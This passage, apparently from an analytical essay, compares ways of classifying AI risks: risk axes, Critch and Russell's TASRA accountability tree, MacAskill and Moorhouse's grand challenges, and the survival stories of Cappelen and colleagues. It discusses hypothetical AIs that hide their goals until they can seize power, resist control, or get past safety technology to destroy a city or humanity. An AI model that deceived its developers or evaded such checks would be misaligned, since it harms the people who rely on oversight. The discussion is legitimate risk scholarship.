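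It does not disappear for gradual disempowerment, because labour economists and political scientists each studied only part of the problem. Neither group had to ask what happens if wages collapse and the state stops needing taxpayers at the same time. If Dafoe is right about historians of technology, the scholars best placed to study such long-run changes had mostly stopped asking about them.

### Cases that do not fit

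Races between developers are a structural risk, because one team cannot end the race by slowing down. The framing account predicts that researchers would have neglected them, yet Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model of such a race in 2013, six years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's essay. Game theorists already had tools for such problems, and the race in the model ended with a powerful AI going wrong, which the modellers' colleagues already feared. A defender of the framing account could argue that researchers noticed races because races led to a familiar kind of accident.

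Power grabs with obedient AI are the opposite case. They are ordinary misuse, since someone deliberately uses AI to harm others, so they should have received attention, but for years they got no detailed treatment. One can explain this by switching to the axis between one power and many, where people mostly asked whether the dominant AI would be aligned. But with five axes to choose from, one can explain almost any pattern of attention after the fact. Such an explanation would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict which risk researchers would neglect next.

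The axes may also have followed researchers' existing interests. Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents in response to people who were already working on agents. The term "structural risk" is a clearer example, because Dafoe wrote his thesis on technological determinism in the early 2010s, years before he and Zwetsloot applied the word "structural" to AI.

The axes can't explain why the founders cared about misaligned AI, and the founders' interests may have shaped the axes. But the axes could have influenced which questions seemed important to people who joined later. If 80,000 Hours' estimates are right, more than nine in ten of the people who worked full-time on AI risk in 2025 arrived after 2017, by which time others had been arguing about takeoff, singletons and agents for years.

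### Other ways to divide the risks

Dafoe's three perspectives on AI were one alternative to the axes, and others have since proposed classifications that bring different risks into view. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sorted harms to whole societies by who is accountable for them. They borrowed the format from safety engineers, who use trees of yes-or-no questions to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail:

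1. Is one group, such as a company or an army, mainly accountable for creating the AI? If not, the problem is diffusion of responsibility.
2. Did the creators expect it to have a major effect on society? If not, the effect was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, the effect was worse than expected.
4. Did they intend to harm anyone? If not, they were wilfully indifferent.
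5. Were they acting for a state? If not, it is criminal weaponization, and if so, state weaponization.

Asking the opening question helps identify harms that no single creator causes. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, scientists, employers and the police all contribute to a result that none of them intends. The scientists release a free program that can predict whether someone is likely to be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find jobs, and some turn to theft. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people, and news of the arrests makes the program's next predictions worse.

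The tree is less useful for spotting an AI that deceives its makers. The later questions are all about what the creators expected or intended, not what the system is trying to do. If well-meaning developers build an AI that hides its goals until it can seize power, the harm counts as "worse than expected", the same category as an email assistant that makes its users anxious. Critch and Russell discuss deception and self-preservation in their text, but someone who used only the tree could miss the difference between these two cases.

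MacAskill and Moorhouse made a list of grand challenges instead of a tree. They call a development a grand challenge if decisions about how to handle it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent of the difference in value between immediate extinction and the best possible civilization. This definition covers more than existential risks. A technology that might let a dictatorship keep 1 per cent of all resources forever could meet it, even if everyone else flourished.

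Forethought's paper lists harm to AI systems themselves, which is hard to place on any of the five axes because they all concern harm to people. Nobody knows which AI systems, if any, could be conscious, and companies have reasons to obscure the answer. Customers who want a companion may prefer an AI that seems to have feelings, whether or not it does. But a company that owns AI workers may find it convenient to train them to deny being sentient or say they prefer to serve. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the possible result to factory-farmed chickens bred to grow as fast as possible.

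Gradual disempowerment is less visible in the list. It appears mainly under "value erosion", one of several items in a section on competitive pressures, while concentration of power and damage to public reasoning have their own sections. Kulveit and colleagues were concerned with how these problems reinforce one another, which is easy to overlook in a list of separate challenges.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, started from four ways humanity might survive. AI may never become extremely powerful, because the science is too hard or because people ban the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals may give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that tries. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has an even chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5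 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent.

Leonard Dung pointed out that Cappelen and colleagues had left out a multipolar story, in which aligned AIs keep misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues accepted it as a fifth story. If it also had an even chance of working, the estimated risk would fall to about 3 per cent, so a missing category can distort an estimate as well as people's attention.

The survival stories show how preventing an accident could be dangerous. In one scenario from Cappelen and colleagues, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned the research in time.

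Cappelen and colleagues recommend that safety advocates use accidents, when they happen, to push for a ban, but they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen. Vredenburgh worries that their advice could lead a regulator to keep the rules loose in the hope of a useful accident, which would treat the victims as a means to an end.

Some forms of gradual disempowerment are overlooked because they count as survival. Cappelen and colleagues define existential risk to include extinction, near-extinction and the loss of all meaningful choice, but not a "mere loss of control". Under their definition, a world in which AI systems govern while people live comfortable private lives would count as a success.

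Vredenburgh also objected that the model assumes a decisive catastrophe, whereas harms could accumulate even if AI never became extremely powerful. A collapse might then come without useful warning. Before a financial crisis, for example, banks ran down their cash reserves for years, but because they could still borrow from one another, there were few failures that might have led to stricter rules.

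Cappelen and colleagues replied that their model can include slow catastrophes. If fairly weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years, it would count as powerful enough to destroy humanity, and the story in which the science is too hard would have failed. This keeps the definitions consistent but makes their practical advice harder to follow. They had written that if technical barriers hold AI back, people need to do very little to avoid destruction. But if AI can be dangerous through its effects over centuries, nobody can tell from the abilities of current systems whether such barriers would be enough.
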